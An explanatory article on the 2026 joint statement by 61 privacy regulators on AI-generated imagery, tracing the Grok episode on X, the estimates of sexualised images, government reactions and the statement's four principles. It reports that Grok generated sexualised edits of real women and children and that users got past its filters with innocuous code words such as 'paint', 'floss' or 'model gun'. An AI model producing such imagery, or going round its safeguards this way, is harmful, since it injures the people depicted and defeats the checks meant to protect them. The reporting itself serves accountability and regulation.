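# The 2026 joint statement by 61 privacy regulators on AI-generated imagery

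## What happened with AI image tools in the winter of 2025–26?

On 23 February 2026, 61 data protection and privacy authorities published the Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy. It addresses AI systems that make realistic pictures and videos of real people without their knowledge or consent. A working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide forum of such authorities, coordinated the text. Less than two months earlier, users of the social network X had used its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce very large numbers of sexualised versions of photographs of women and children.

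### Edited photos, deepfakes and privacy regulators

An image generator is an AI system that makes or edits pictures or video on request. To edit a photo, the user supplies it and types an instruction, such as "put her in a bikini". The system produces a new picture that follows the instruction but keeps much of the original, especially the face. It generates the body from patterns learnt from other pictures, because it has no information about what is under the clothes. Friends, colleagues and strangers can still recognise the person from the face, even though the body is fictitious. *Grok Image Generation Release* (2024), by Grok's developer xAI, describes one such system, code-named Aurora. xAI trained this network on "billions of examples from the internet" to predict the next token (the next small piece) in a mixture of text and image data. Because Aurora takes in pictures as well as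 words, it can alter a photo that the user provides.

Such a picture is a deepfake, a realistic picture, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI. Some definitions include invented people and objects, but here the word means only deepfakes that show a real person. The term overlaps with non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual or nude pictures of a person, real or fabricated, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. Leaked private photographs and faked nudes both count. Sexual images of children are called child sexual abuse material, and consent is not part of that definition.

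A privacy regulator is a public authority that supervises how organisations use information about people. It takes complaints, opens investigations, demands answers and documents, and decides whether an organisation has broken privacy law. Its powers after that depend on the country. Regulators in the EU and the UK can order a company to stop using data and can fine it, while Canada's works mainly through findings and recommendations. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) is a good example of this work and the most detailed official chronology of the Grok episode. The Commissioner's office took written submissions from both companies, reviewed their internal risk assessments, and recommended that they suspend the image feature, but they declined.

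### Before Grok

People were faking nude pictures of women they knew long before chatbots could do it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes how users of the anonymous forum 4chan posted photographs and asked others to doctor them, at first in Adobe Photoshop and more recently with AI. In the study's hand-labelled sample of posts from one 4chan board, 86.1% were requests for fabricated sexual images. From about 2019, "undressing" or "nudify" apps automated the work.

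*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, identified 16,876 requests for AI-made nudes, about three quarters of which concerned people who were not famous. Requesters relied on strangers to make the pictures. The study could match only 22.6% of the requests to a reply that supplied one, which suggests that most went unfilled.

X had a problem with sexualized images before the winter. Marsh's *Sexualized images on X*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch, argues that AI-made sexual images on the network extended well beyond Grok, and quotes a post that invited readers to see a neighbour "without clothes". 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* (2026) says the Grok episode followed years of abuse on the platform.

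### From August 2024 to the "Edit Image" button

Grok, released in November 2023, gained image generation in August 2024. The first version used a model from another company, Black Forest Labs, and was available only to paying X users. NPR's *X's chatbot can now generate AI images* (2024) found few restrictions. Its reporters obtained fake security-camera footage of people stuffing ballot boxes, which ChatGPT refused to make from the same prompt. Restrictions then appeared from one day to the next. By that Friday Grok would no longer draw people holding guns, though the reporters got around this by asking for a "model gun". The pattern set in that first week, of releasing the tool and adding limits after outsiders had shown what was missing, mattered later.

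Aurora replaced the outside model in December 2024. In March 2025, xAI added image generation to the @Grok account, which posts a reply when someone on X tags it in a conversation. About a month later, the account could also edit pictures. Much of the early use was harmless. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges with the account from that spring, lists "Ghibli this photo" and "Make this car black" among its examples of image requests.

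The important change was that the altered pictures could now appear in public. Pictures that users made in Grok's chat window on X, or in the standalone app and website, stayed private unless the user shared a link, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explains that @Grok's replies in a public thread were public by default. A stranger could now ask for an altered picture of a woman beneath her post, and it would appear there, where she and her followers could see it.

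In May 2025, Laura Newcombe reported in Gizmodo that people on X were replying to women's photos with "remove her clothes" and Grok was returning pictures of the women in lingerie or bikinis. Grok rejected requests for full nudity. Dozens of users seemed to be involved at that stage, and the reports died down. The following winter, Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for “nudifying” photos* (2026) noted that X's AI was in trouble over the same request for the second time.

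In July 2025 xAI released a stronger model, Grok Imagine, that better preserved the likeness of the original face. In August it added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity, on its website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including those posted by other people. According to PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025), a user could hover over an image, click the button, type the change and get the new version in seconds. The feature was on by default, and people who posted pictures could not opt out. The button sent users to Grok's website to make the edit, and they could then post the result on X.

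### The flood

On 28 December the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls in sexualised clothing, estimating their ages at 12 to 16. X Corp., which runs X, and xAI say they began investigating that day. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. In a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that @Grok's output rose from 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December to more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

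The new button, which press accounts usually blame, seems to have been only part of the cause. It had been live for a week when the numbers jumped, and the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the trouble occurred mainly through the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photos since spring. The button made it ordinary to edit other people's pictures on X, but Musk's post probably did more to start the craze.

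The companies told the Commissioner that "adversarial users" had circumvented the safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". Bouchaud (2026) found much blunter requests in *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics. Beneath one post, strangers had typed prompts such as "put her in a tiny black bikini", along with far more explicit ones, and Grok had produced the pictures. Code words may explain some of the output, but not the images that users requested openly. The Washington Post noted that OpenAI and Google had relatively strict rules about what their chatbots would generate.

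Bouchaud also examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok for any purpose. About 95% were replies, nearly all to someone else's post. Only three in ten users who asked for images had a profile picture that showed a face, and 83% of those users appeared male. Public figures appeared in 6% of the images, so most of the people shown were presumably ordinary users or minor influencers.

Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, documented AI-generated pictures that put a bikini on the corpse of a woman a US immigration agent had killed days earlier, and a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune (2026) that users had made explicit pictures from photos on her profile, including some that showed her as a minor.

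On 8 January (9 January in some accounts), X limited image generation through @Grok to paying subscribers. In mid-January, it announced a block on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

### How many pictures?

Two organisations published estimates of the total on 22 January. The larger estimate came from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online harm. The Center drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool classed an image as sexualised if it was photorealistic and showed a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. For images of children, researchers also checked by hand that the person was clearly under 18.

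The tool flagged 12,995 of the 20,000, and the rest is multiplication:

- 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.64975, or about 65%.
- 0.64975 × 4.6 million ≈ 2.99 million. The Center's published figure, 3,002,712, implies that it used an unrounded total of about 4.62 million.
- For children, 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%, and 0.505% of 4.62 million is about 23,300. The Center gives 23,338.

Because the random sample is so large, the first estimate has a 95% margin of sampling error of only about 30,000 images either way. The children's figure is based on 101 pictures, which gives a 95% range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range includes errors made by the classifier. The Center reports that its tool has an F1 score of 95%, which reflects both the sexualised images it missed and the harmless ones it wrongly flagged.

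The bigger limitation is that the Center did not see the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether the person had consented, whether the original was already sexualised, or whether there was an original at all. Three million is an estimate of sexualised pictures, and the number of non-consensual deepfakes among them is unknown. Later accounts blur this distinction. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada, for example, cites the Center's figure as 3 million "sexualized deepfakes", though the Commissioner takes no position on the precise volume.

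Conger and colleagues used a different method to reach 1.8 million. They took the number of images @Grok had posted, 4.4 million, from the analytics company Tweet Binder. They then ran two AI models on 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find pictures containing women and the other to judge whether those pictures were sexual, and people checked a selection. At least 41% were classified as sexual images of women, and applying that share to the 4.4 million gives 1.8 million.

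The Times estimate of 1.8 million and the Center's estimate of 3 million differ mostly because they covered different people and periods, and because the Times chose a deliberately cautious threshold. The Times counted only images of women, over nine days, while the Center counted images of men, women and children over 11 days. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost two million of the Center's three million showed women, which is close to the Times figure even though the two teams used separate data and classifiers.

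Bouchaud did not estimate a total. He collected 20,000 @Grok images from 25 December to 1 January and had a Google model describe each one; 53% contained people in "minimal attire" such as underwear or bikinis. His collection ended just as the surge began, he did not claim it was exhaustive, and his category is narrower than the Center's, so his lower share is unsurprising. About 2% of the images, or 400, showed someone who looked 18 or younger, but most of those were not sexualised. Checking them by hand, he found 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of his collection, compared with the Center's 0.5%.

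Earlier estimates vary far more. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that makes AI-detection software, saw about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, but only in the stream it was observing. The researcher Genevieve Oh counted more than 6,000 an hour in early January and classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, according to TechSpot (2026). Her rate is a little over 100 a minute, compared with the Center's average of 190.

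All of these figures cover only pictures posted on X, so even the highest leaves out a large part of the activity. Nobody outside xAI could count what people made privately in the app or on the website, and xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that it had no reliable way to break down the harmful images there. AI Forensics examined some two thousand user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The brief does not present them as a random sample, so they are weak evidence of how common such use was, but they show that the private service produced far more graphic material than the public account.

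For scale, Conger and colleagues cite Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The forum took years to build that collection. The Center estimates that Grok produced more than 43,000 sexualised pictures in about four hours, though the comparison is loose because a video takes more work than a still.

### The first government reactions

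Governments responded within days. French ministers denounced "manifestly illegal content", and prosecutors expanded an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful material, review Grok's design and governance, and report back. On 8 January the European Commission told X to keep all internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. By 12 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had opened an investigation. California's attorney general opened one on 14 January.

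Most of these bodies were ministries, prosecutors and media regulators applying laws on illegal content. Privacy law was less prominent. Fortune (2026) noted on 6 January that the Brazilian lawmaker Erika Hilton had reported Grok and X to the national data protection authority as well as to prosecutors. On 15 January the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened two complaints on the office's own initiative, one against X Corp. and one against xAI. The complaints concerned whether the companies had valid consent from the people in the pictures to use their personal information in this way, and whether a reasonable person would consider that use appropriate.

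## What does the joint statement ask of companies?

In the *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), 61 privacy regulators ask organisations to obey existing law, follow four broad principles and talk to regulators. The statement is about 400 words long, excluding the list of signatories, and creates no new legal duties.

### The concern and the reminder of existing law

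The signatories begin with AI systems that make realistic images and videos of "identifiable individuals without their knowledge and consent", and are particularly concerned about those built into widely accessible social media platforms. This closely describes Grok on X, but the signatories name no company or product, as Jahangir notes in *Privacy Regulators in 61 Countries Back Enforcement Against AI Deepfakes* (2026). The harms they list are non-consensual intimate imagery, defamatory depictions and "other harmful content featuring real individuals". Their concerns would therefore include a fake video of a shopkeeper taking a bribe as well as a faked nude. They worry most about harms to children and other vulnerable groups, including cyber-bullying and exploitation.

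The phrase "knowledge and consent" is ambiguous. Read strictly, it could leave out a woman who knows about a picture but never agreed to it, such as someone who watched @Grok post one beneath her own photo. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators and also signed the statement, wrote "knowledge or consent" in its summary, *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. The signatories almost certainly meant "or", since they later refer to "non-consensual" content.

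The signatories use the word "must" once, when they remind all organisations "developing and using AI content generation systems" that they must follow the law, including data protection and privacy rules. This is the strongest language in the text, but it only restates duties that organisations already have. The signatories cite no statute and do not explain how privacy law applies to an AI-generated image of a body that never existed.

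The reminder applies well beyond xAI. "Organisations" includes public bodies, and the signatories address users of these systems as well as developers. It covers an app that rents another company's model and an advertising agency that makes pictures with it. The signatories do not specify which measures developers should take and which users should take, even though the agency cannot retrain a model it rents.

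Read literally, the joint statement does not address websites that only host finished images, because they neither develop nor use image generators. This is a serious omission because most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on sexual deepfakes of women in the European Parliament.

The person who types the request is not an organisation either, and only one sentence in the joint statement clearly applies to them. In it, the signatories write that creating non-consensual intimate imagery "can constitute a criminal offence in many jurisdictions", but they do not list the jurisdictions. The sentence covers making such images even if nobody shares them, but it does not cover defamatory images. *Guernsey joins International Data Protection Authorities in signing Joint Statement* reports that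 Guernsey's regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Authority (ODPA), issued a separate advisory with its counterparts in Jersey and the Isle of Man on how people can protect themselves and others.

### The four principles

The signatories then switch from "must" to "should". They write that legal requirements vary, but "fundamental principles should guide all organisations" that develop and use these systems. They introduce the four principles with the word "including", so the list is not exhaustive.

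"Should" does not mean that the principles are optional everywhere. Twelve members of the same working group also used the word in the *Joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2023), on the automated copying of people's information from websites. They explained that many of their recommendations were explicit statutory requirements in some jurisdictions. The 2026 signatories give no such explanation, so a company must work out for itself which of the four principles are already legal duties where it operates.

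The first principle is to implement "robust safeguards" to prevent the misuse of personal information and the generation of non-consensual intimate imagery and other harmful material, particularly material that shows children. Deleting images after people complain is therefore not enough. In their closing call, the signatories add that safeguards should be in place "from the outset", whereas xAI repeatedly released image tools and added limits later.

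The joint statement does not specify how robust safeguards must be. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate for Grok works out at about 270,000 sexualised pictures a day. A filter that stopped 95% of those would still let through more than 13,000 a day, and neither a company nor a regulator could tell from the joint statement whether that filter was adequate.

Under the second principle, organisations should ensure "meaningful transparency" about a system's capabilities, safeguards and acceptable uses, and about the consequences of misusing it. The joint statement does not specify who this information is for or how much of it a company should disclose. Users clearly need to know the acceptable uses and the consequences of misuse. Information about capabilities and safeguards would be at least as useful to regulators and researchers, but a detailed description of a filter also helps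 people get around it.

This principle covers the system, and the signatories do not ask companies to label the pictures it makes. The EU does require labels, as Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?* (2026) discusses. A label would do little for a woman in a faked nude, because viewers recognise her whether or not they believe the picture. It could do more for the shopkeeper in the bribery video, because the video harms him mainly if people think it is real.

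The third principle says that organisations should give individuals "effective and accessible mechanisms" to request the removal of harmful content that involves personal information, and should "respond rapidly to such requests". The signatories set no specific deadline. Taken literally, the wording would allow an organisation to refuse a request if it responded rapidly.

Some governments were already more specific. Four days before the joint statement, the UK's prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that tech companies would have to remove intimate images shared without consent within 48 hours. According to Smalley's *Global data protection authorities warn generative AI companies against replicating real people*, companies that failed to do so would face fines of up to 10% of their "qualifying" global revenue, and the government could block their services. Shultz and colleagues report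 that both the US and the UK had 48-hour rules by October 2026, but that neither the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, nor its Digital Services Act for online platforms set a fixed deadline. A time limit in the joint statement would therefore have gone beyond the rules that its EU signatories apply.

People also have to find an image of themselves before they can ask for its removal. Shultz and colleagues criticize the EU's rules for this, and the criticism applies equally to the third principle.

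The fourth principle asks for "enhanced safeguards" for children and for clear, age-appropriate information for children, parents, guardians and educators. The first principle mentions children as the people in the pictures. The fourth seems to treat them as possible users too, since information for pupils and teachers makes most sense if pupils might make fakes of classmates. "Enhanced" presumably means stronger than the "robust" safeguards of the first principle, but the signatories define neither term. They do not mention a minimum age or age checks.

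### What the regulators promise

The signatories write that the harms "call for urgent regulatory attention", but say only that they "aim to share information on their approaches", which can include enforcement, policy and education, where appropriate and as far as the law allows. Sharing an approach is much less than sharing evidence from an investigation.

Some accounts describe the information sharing in firmer terms than the statement does. ODPA, which runs the working group's secretariat, and the law firm Matheson, in *Global DPAs Issue Joint Statement On AI-Generated Imagery* (2026), both wrote that the signatories "commit to" sharing information. In the statement itself, the phrase "shared commitment" refers to addressing a global risk in general. The working group's co-chairs told Jahangir that laws can limit the sharing of personal data, for example, but that regulators can discuss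 "the vast majority of compliance activities" to some extent.

The signatories do not threaten enforcement in the joint statement, though some were blunter individually. William Malcolm, an executive director at the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said the regulator would take action where organisations had not met their obligations (ICO, *International Data Protection Authorities issue joint statement on privacy risks*, 2026).

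The signatories close by asking organisations to "engage proactively with regulators", build in safeguards from the start and make sure that technological progress does not undermine privacy, dignity, safety and other fundamental rights. They do not ask for written replies, and the only contact detail they give is the secretariat's email address.

### What the text leaves out

The joint statement contains no penalties or technical standards. The signatories do not mention privacy impact assessments, the written studies of privacy risks that companies make before a launch. They also do not discuss where developers get the photographs they use to train image generators.

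The most important term left undefined is "harmful", because almost every request in the text depends on it. The opening concern about consent covers, on its face, any realistic AI picture of a real person who did not agree to it, including a harmless one. The principles on safeguards and removal are narrower because they mostly target harmful content. A faked nude clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a realistic AI video that mocks a president would, or a news organisation's reconstruction of a politician's private meeting. Both show identifiable people who probably did not consent, and both could damage a reputation. The signatories do not mention satire or journalism, so any protection for such work has to come from national law.

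The working group's 2023 statement on data scraping was much more specific. It listed controls such as limits on how many profiles an account may visit per hour or day. The signatories sent it to six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and X Corp., invited replies within a month and warned that they might publish the replies. Talks followed, and 14 months after the first statement the regulators issued a *Concluding joint statement on data scraping and the protection of privacy* (2024). They reported that social media companies had generally confirmed using many of the listed measures, and warned that companies without adequate safeguards could face enforcement action.

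A regulator can check a company's answer about whether it limits profile visits, but a company asked whether its safeguards are robust will say yes. X Corp. and xAI told the Canadian Commissioner that users had circumvented Grok's safeguards, so by their own account they had some in December. They could have claimed to be following the statement's first principle, on safeguards, while Grok was generating large numbers of these images.

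However, there are good reasons to keep the statement short, one being that specific controls quickly become outdated. By 2024 the companies were telling regulators that scrapers used AI bots that could imitate real users, which weakens controls designed to spot automated behaviour. A general duty to prevent harmful pictures applies to new image generators as well as current ones. Broad wording is also easier for authorities with different laws to accept. Sixty-one regulators signed the short statement, compared with the twelve that issued the detailed 2023 text, although the outcry over Grok may explain much of that difference.

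The statement's short form seems reasonable because regulators issued it within weeks of the events, provided that a more detailed text follows, as one did with scraping. Regulators discussed deepfakes again at a gathering in November 2026, according to Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026).

### Common errors in accounts of the statement

Sixty-one authorities signed the statement. Of these, 41 are national, 18 cover provinces, cities, territories and financial free zones, and two are EU bodies. Five of the signatories are Canadian. Jahangir's headline and Smalley's opening sentence mistakenly refer to 61 countries. The Swiss regulator, itself a signatory, also mistakenly wrote of "sixty other national data protection authorities" in *Joint statement on AI-generated images* (2026).

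The working group coordinated the text, and Hong Kong's regulator (PCPD), one of the group's co-chairs, says in *Privacy Commissioner Interviewed by Media to Explain the Global Joint Statement* (2026) that it initiated the joint action. *EDPS and 61 data protection authorities issue joint warning on AI-generated imagery*, published by the digital policy site CADE, wrongly says that the EDPS led the initiative. Its title also implies 62 signatories, but the EDPS is one of the 61.

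The statement is dated 23 February 2026, but some law firms published their summaries in March, so readers could mistake a summary's date for the statement's. Ravia and Hammer's *61 Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery* (2026) appeared on 1 March. Matheson's summary, published on 4 March, gives the correct February date.

Other errors change what the regulators asked for. Smalley writes that the regulators warned that safeguards "must be established" against defamatory depictions. The principle on safeguards uses "should", and none of the four principles mentions defamation by name. Jahangir's article is the most useful independent analysis of the statement, but it attributes the phrases "serious harm" and "significant risks to individuals' privacy and personal data" to the signatories, and neither is in the text. It also presents them as declaring that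 non-consensual intimate imagery is a privacy violation. They may well believe that, but they wrote only that AI systems must comply with privacy law and that making such imagery can be a crime.

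## How did 61 authorities come to sign the same text?

The joint statement appeared eight weeks after the @Grok account posted an apology for its picture of two girls in sexualised clothing. Regulators agreed on a text this quickly in part because they already had a permanent group for such work. The group had written one joint statement before, on data scraping, and then spent months discussing it with the companies concerned.

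### The Global Privacy Assembly

Privacy regulators have met as a worldwide body since 1979. They called it the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners until 2019, when they renamed it the Global Privacy Assembly (GPA). PrivCom, Bermuda's privacy regulator, puts the GPA's membership at more than 130 authorities. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, has chaired it since the autumn of 2025, and the Philippine regulator runs its secretariat, according to the GPA's *Newsletter* (2026).

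Members of the Global Privacy Assembly meet once a year, partly behind closed doors, and adopt resolutions that set out the Assembly's formal positions. Its *Adopted Resolutions* lists three from the September 2025 meeting in Seoul, on the personal data used to train AI models, human oversight of decisions that involve AI, and digital education. *GPA 2025 AI development and human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes them as much more narrowly focused on AI than the five resolutions of 2024 or the seven of 2023. Regulators therefore had some shared positions on AI before the Grok episode, although none of the three resolutions was about fake pictures of real people.

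Each authority signed the joint statement for itself rather than adopting it as a GPA resolution, and the dozens of GPA members that did not sign have taken no position on it. A resolution would normally have waited for the next annual meeting in November 2026, nine months after the statement.

### The enforcement working group

The Assembly made its International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group (IEWG) permanent after its 2019 conference in Tirana. Earlier groups of this kind had been temporary. The privacy regulators of Canada, Colombia, Norway, Guernsey and Hong Kong chair it together. Guernsey took over the secretariat from Colombia in January 2025. Any privacy regulator may ask to join.

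The Global Privacy Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2025) mostly describes regulators exchanging professional knowledge. In closed enforcement sessions, originally called "safe space" sessions, members discuss current cross-border problems and look for chances to act jointly. Sessions in 2022–23 dealt with TikTok and ChatGPT. The UK's ICO hosted the first session of 2025, on age verification and recommender systems, the software that chooses what a user sees next. Separate training sessions cover practical matters such as handling complaint backlogs, running investigations and setting priorities.

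The group also maintains a handbook on how authorities can prepare for a joint case and what tends to go wrong, and an online map of cases with effects beyond one country. The map includes the enforcement tool the regulator used and any form of cooperation. By July 2025, the group had not updated the handbook for four years, and the map's records ended in mid-2024, before Grok could generate images. The group planned to update both.

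The working group has no legal powers of its own. It cannot open an investigation, demand documents or fine a company, and it cannot make a member do so. Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum told Jahangir that the law requires EU regulators to cooperate with each other, whereas the 61 signatories are "not bound by an international mechanism with legal effects".

European regulators were already looking at this weakness. Three weeks before the joint statement, the EDPB published a study it had commissioned on how its members work with regulators outside Europe. The study, *Report on International Data Protection Enforcement Cooperation* (2026), covers the binding and non-binding instruments members can use and what they could borrow from consumer protection and competition law.

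### The precedent of data scraping

The data-scraping statement of August 2023 grew out of one of the closed enforcement sessions. Its twelve signatories feared that people would use scraped data for purposes such as spam, identity fraud and facial recognition databases.

The signatories started from the legal position that, in most jurisdictions, personal information stays protected even when anyone can see it online. This also matters for Grok because many of the photographs that strangers asked @Grok to alter were public. The signatories concluded that social networks must protect such information from third parties. They suggested limiting profile visits, monitoring how quickly new accounts start looking up other users, blocking suspicious internet addresses, and sending legal demands to known scrapers. They also advised users on privacy settings and what to post.

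According to the copy published by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, six companies received the text directly: the owners of YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram, LinkedIn, Weibo and X. Over the following months, the regulators corresponded and met online with several of them, though apparently not all six. An industry alliance against unauthorised scraping and a commercial data-scraping company, neither of which had received the text, also came forward.

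These talks gave the regulators practical detail they had lacked in 2023. Companies described further defences, such as random account addresses and varying page layouts, which make a site harder for a program to navigate. They also said they let some partners collect data under contract, but find it hard to check whether those partners use it only as agreed.

The regulators answered this last point in their concluding statement of October 2024, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also published. They wrote that a contract cannot by itself make scraping lawful, so a company that permits scraping must monitor what its partners do and enforce the terms. They added that small companies have the same duty to protect people's data as large ones and can meet it with cheaper tools. They also told companies to follow privacy law when training AI models on their own users' data.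 The 2026 joint statement leaves out training data, but regulators from 13 of the 16 jurisdictions behind the 2024 text also signed it, and they had already stated a position on the subject.

Two more members endorsed the first statement after its publication, and by October 2024, 16 members supported both texts. The four additions were Guernsey, Israel, Monaco and Spain.

The regulators were pleased with the result and thanked the companies for helping them set expectations "without the need for formal, resource-intensive enforcement action". However, they relied largely on the companies' own accounts of their defences, and the concluding statement contains no figures on whether scraping fell. The precedent is good evidence that a joint text can start detailed talks with large companies, but it does little to show that such a text makes people's data safer.

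### A shorter text and a different method

In 2026 the working group kept the joint signature from this method but dropped most of the rest. The joint statement does not provide for a round of talks like the one on scraping.

The joint statement also does not ask for testing or measurement. In 2023 the regulators asked companies to routinely stress-test their controls and collect figures on scraping incidents. The equivalent for an image generator would be to ask its developer to attack its own filters before launch and record how many harmful requests got through. Regulators could compare these figures between companies and over time.

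One likely reason for the change is that formal investigations were already under way. By late February the Canadian, British and Irish regulators had all opened inquiries into Grok, X or xAI. Investigators can use legal powers to put detailed questions to a company, so a friendly letter asking how it complies would have added little and might have confused matters. The scraping talks, by contrast, took the place of formal action. This would explain why the working group did not write to X and xAI, but not why it did not write to the many other companies that offer image generators. A letter to the ten largest, say, would have taken little effort and might have produced the kind of detail that the scraping talks did.

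The way authorities joined also seems to have changed. Authorities endorsed the scraping statements as members of the working group. The 2026 list calls them only "co-signatories" and describes the working group as the coordinator. Regulators outside the group could apparently sign too, which would help explain the rise from 16 names to 61.

The signatories also varied in rank. Most were commissioners or heads of authorities, but the head of international work signed for Norway, the director of legal affairs for Burkina Faso, and the deputy commissioner for Germany's federal regulator. Three commissioners signed for Ireland, and the entry for Mexico's national regulator has no name. Authorities evidently did not all need the same level of approval, and a text with no new duties was presumably easier to approve than a joint investigation would have been.

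### Who signed

The list that the EDPS published contains 61 authorities from every inhabited continent. Nearly half are European.

| Region | National | Territories | Regional and free-zone | EU bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 21 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 29 |
| Americas | 9 | 1 | 7 | – | 17 |
| Asia, Middle East and Oceania | 5 | 1 | 3 | – | 9 |
| Africa | 6 | – | – | – | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 61 |

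The six territories are Bermuda, Gibraltar, Guernsey, Hong Kong, the Isle of Man and Jersey. The regional group includes four Canadian provinces, two Mexican states, the city of Buenos Aires, Queensland, Catalonia and the Basque Country. The other two are financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, business districts with their own data protection regulators. The six African signatories are from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius and Nigeria.

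The total reflects how widely regulators share the concern, but it is a poor measure of their power over any one company. Several authorities in the table oversee overlapping places, as the five Canadian ones do. Others have no authority over companies such as X, including the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions. By contrast, one signatory, Ireland's regulator, leads on X for the whole EU because the company has its European base there, as Zanfir-Fortuna explained to Jahangir.

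Thirteen of the 27 EU countries' national regulators signed in their own name: those of Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Malta, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Slovenia. Anu Talus, who chairs the EDPB, signed for the Board, to which all 27 belong. The other 14 are not signatories, but they are indirectly linked to the text through the Board.

A regulator with a handful of staff can do little alone about a company like X, so small authorities have particular reason to join such efforts. Guernsey's commissioner, Brent Homan, told Guernsey Press that international work gives his office early warning of new risks and access to expertise. Hong Kong's earlier advice to the public on chatbots, for example, helped inspire the advisory on AI-generated imagery that Guernsey issued with Jersey and the Isle of Man. Signing the joint statement is also easy for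 a small authority, since it creates no obligations.

### Who did not sign

No US federal or state body signed. Jahangir points out that the United States, where xAI has its headquarters, has no federal data protection regulator that could have signed. Japan and mainland China are also missing.

Only Queensland's commissioners signed from Australia, and only the Catalan and Basque authorities signed from Spain. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authorities adopted joint statement on AI generated imagery* names both countries in its description of the signatories, which readers could take to mean that their national regulators signed.

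There is no good reason to read these absences as disagreement. Australia's federal regulator and the national regulators of Spain and Morocco did not sign in 2026, but all three signed the concluding statement on scraping in 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly Resolution on collection, use and disclosure of personal data* lists Australia and Spain among the countries behind the Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI training data. Ontario's privacy commissioner, who is not among the Canadian signatories, took part in a training session of the working group in 2024.

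No authority from Indonesia or Malaysia signed, although both countries had blocked Grok altogether in January, a harsher step than anything the joint statement proposes. The list of signatories contains only names, so readers cannot tell from it whether an absent regulator refused, missed the deadline, needed approval that did not come in time, or was never invited.

### What came next

The 2026 statement does not seem to have gained any signatories since it was published, unlike the scraping statement, which gained four in 14 months. Jersey's regulator posted the same 61 names as the EDPS, and later accounts give the same total.

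The Assembly held its next annual meeting in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026, as Cyprus News Agency's *Συμμετοχή Επιτρόπου Προστασίας Δεδομένων σε Διάσκεψη της Global Privacy Assembly* (2026) reported. Deepfakes were among the subjects, but members do not appear to have adopted a resolution on them. *AI and Education*, published by the French regulator CNIL on 3 December, lists resolutions on AI in education, agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own), privacy-enhancing technologies, fighting money laundering, and sharing best practice.

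Two of these resolutions are relevant to the joint statement. Judging by its subject, the one on best practice comes closest to the signatories' aim of sharing their approaches. The one on education sets out 11 principles for AI tools in schools, including privacy protection by design and the privacy impact assessments that the joint statement leaves out. It covers the data that schools and their suppliers handle, so it would help little when one pupil uses a public image generator to make a fake nude of another.

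In May, GPA members had elected Guernsey's regulator, the working group's secretariat, from five candidates to the executive committee, where members plan the Assembly's direction. At the Brussels meeting, it led a panel on protecting children from online harm, with regulators from Australia, Dubai, France, Nigeria and the UK. It led another on how regulators can be effective in the age of AI and why partnerships matter to new and small authorities. Australia's regulator had not signed the February statement, but its place on the first panel is another sign that not signing did not mean a lack of interest.

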